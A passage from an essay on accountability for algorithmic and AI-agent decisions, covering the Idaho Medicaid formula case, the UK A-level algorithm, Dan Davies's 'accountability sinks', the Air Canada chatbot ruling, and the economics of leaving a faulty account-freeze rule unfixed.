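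A dispute in Idaho shows how long a state can resist a challenge. The state used a formula to set care budgets for people on Medicaid, and when recipients challenged cuts, it claimed the formula was a trade secret. Because they couldn't examine the formula, the recipients argued that the state had denied them a meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. That argument led to a 2017 settlement that required the state to replace the formula. By 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began, the state had still not fully carried out the settlement.

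Irene could use the same argument. The chat transcript and the company's failure to name anyone who read her lease would be enough to prove that nobody did, whereas she would need the company's data on thefts to prove that the address rule is unreasonable.

Other disputes ended within a year. In 2020, the British government withdrew an algorithm that had set school-leavers' A-level grades and used their teachers' assessments instead. The harm was immediate, everyone knew who had caused it, and a replacement was ready. Pi and colleagues found the same combination in three other quick successes. They chose well-documented cases from public sources, so their study can't show how often challenges succeed, and it probably misses most of the people who gave up early. But the A-level case suggests another drawback of dismissing the staff who used to review decisions, which is that the operator no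 longer has a replacement ready when somebody proves the software is wrong.

### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which no one who can be reached is responsible for the decision. In one of his examples, airline employees at Amsterdam's airport destroyed 440 squirrels in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The employees were following instructions from officials who weren't there to see the result. An accountability sink can arise without bad intentions, as long as information about what happens to the people affected doesn't reach anyone who could change the policy.

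An AI agent can very effectively keep complaints from reaching the people responsible for a rule. An employee who must repeat a bad rule to angry customers all day may eventually complain to a manager, but the agent that refuses Irene won't, and the person who wrote the address rule never has to talk to her.

The liability rulings partly prevent companies from avoiding responsibility this way. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal rejected the idea that a company could leave responsibility with its chatbot, and the court in the Workday case took a similar view of a supplier that pointed to its customers. But a company can be held liable without anyone in it having to explain what happened. Air Canada sent an employee to represent it, denied Moffatt's claims in a standard form and left out the evidence that mattered. The tribunal could hold those gaps against the airline and order it to pay, but it didn't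 learn who was responsible for the chatbot's advice or why the advice was wrong.

Paying the customers who sue can also be cheaper for a company than finding and fixing the fault. Suppose the address rule wrongly freezes 100 accounts a month and costs each customer $400, or $480,000 a year. If 1% of those customers sue and win, the company pays 12 people $400 each plus a $125 fee, or $6,300. A manager who looked only at that bill would see no reason to spend $50,000 on repairing the rule. A successful group action for all 1,200 customers would make the repair cheaper than paying the claims, but the customers would first have to find one another.

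If the legal department settles each claim from its own budget, even a large payment may leave the team that runs the agent free to carry on as before. The company could prevent this by charging the cost to that team and sending it the claim file.

A regulator can address the problem more directly by requiring a named person to answer for a system. British banks must already name the senior managers responsible for particular areas of their business, and regulators can penalise those managers personally. A similar rule for account freezes would give one manager at Irene's payment company a reason to ask how many other customers had just moved.
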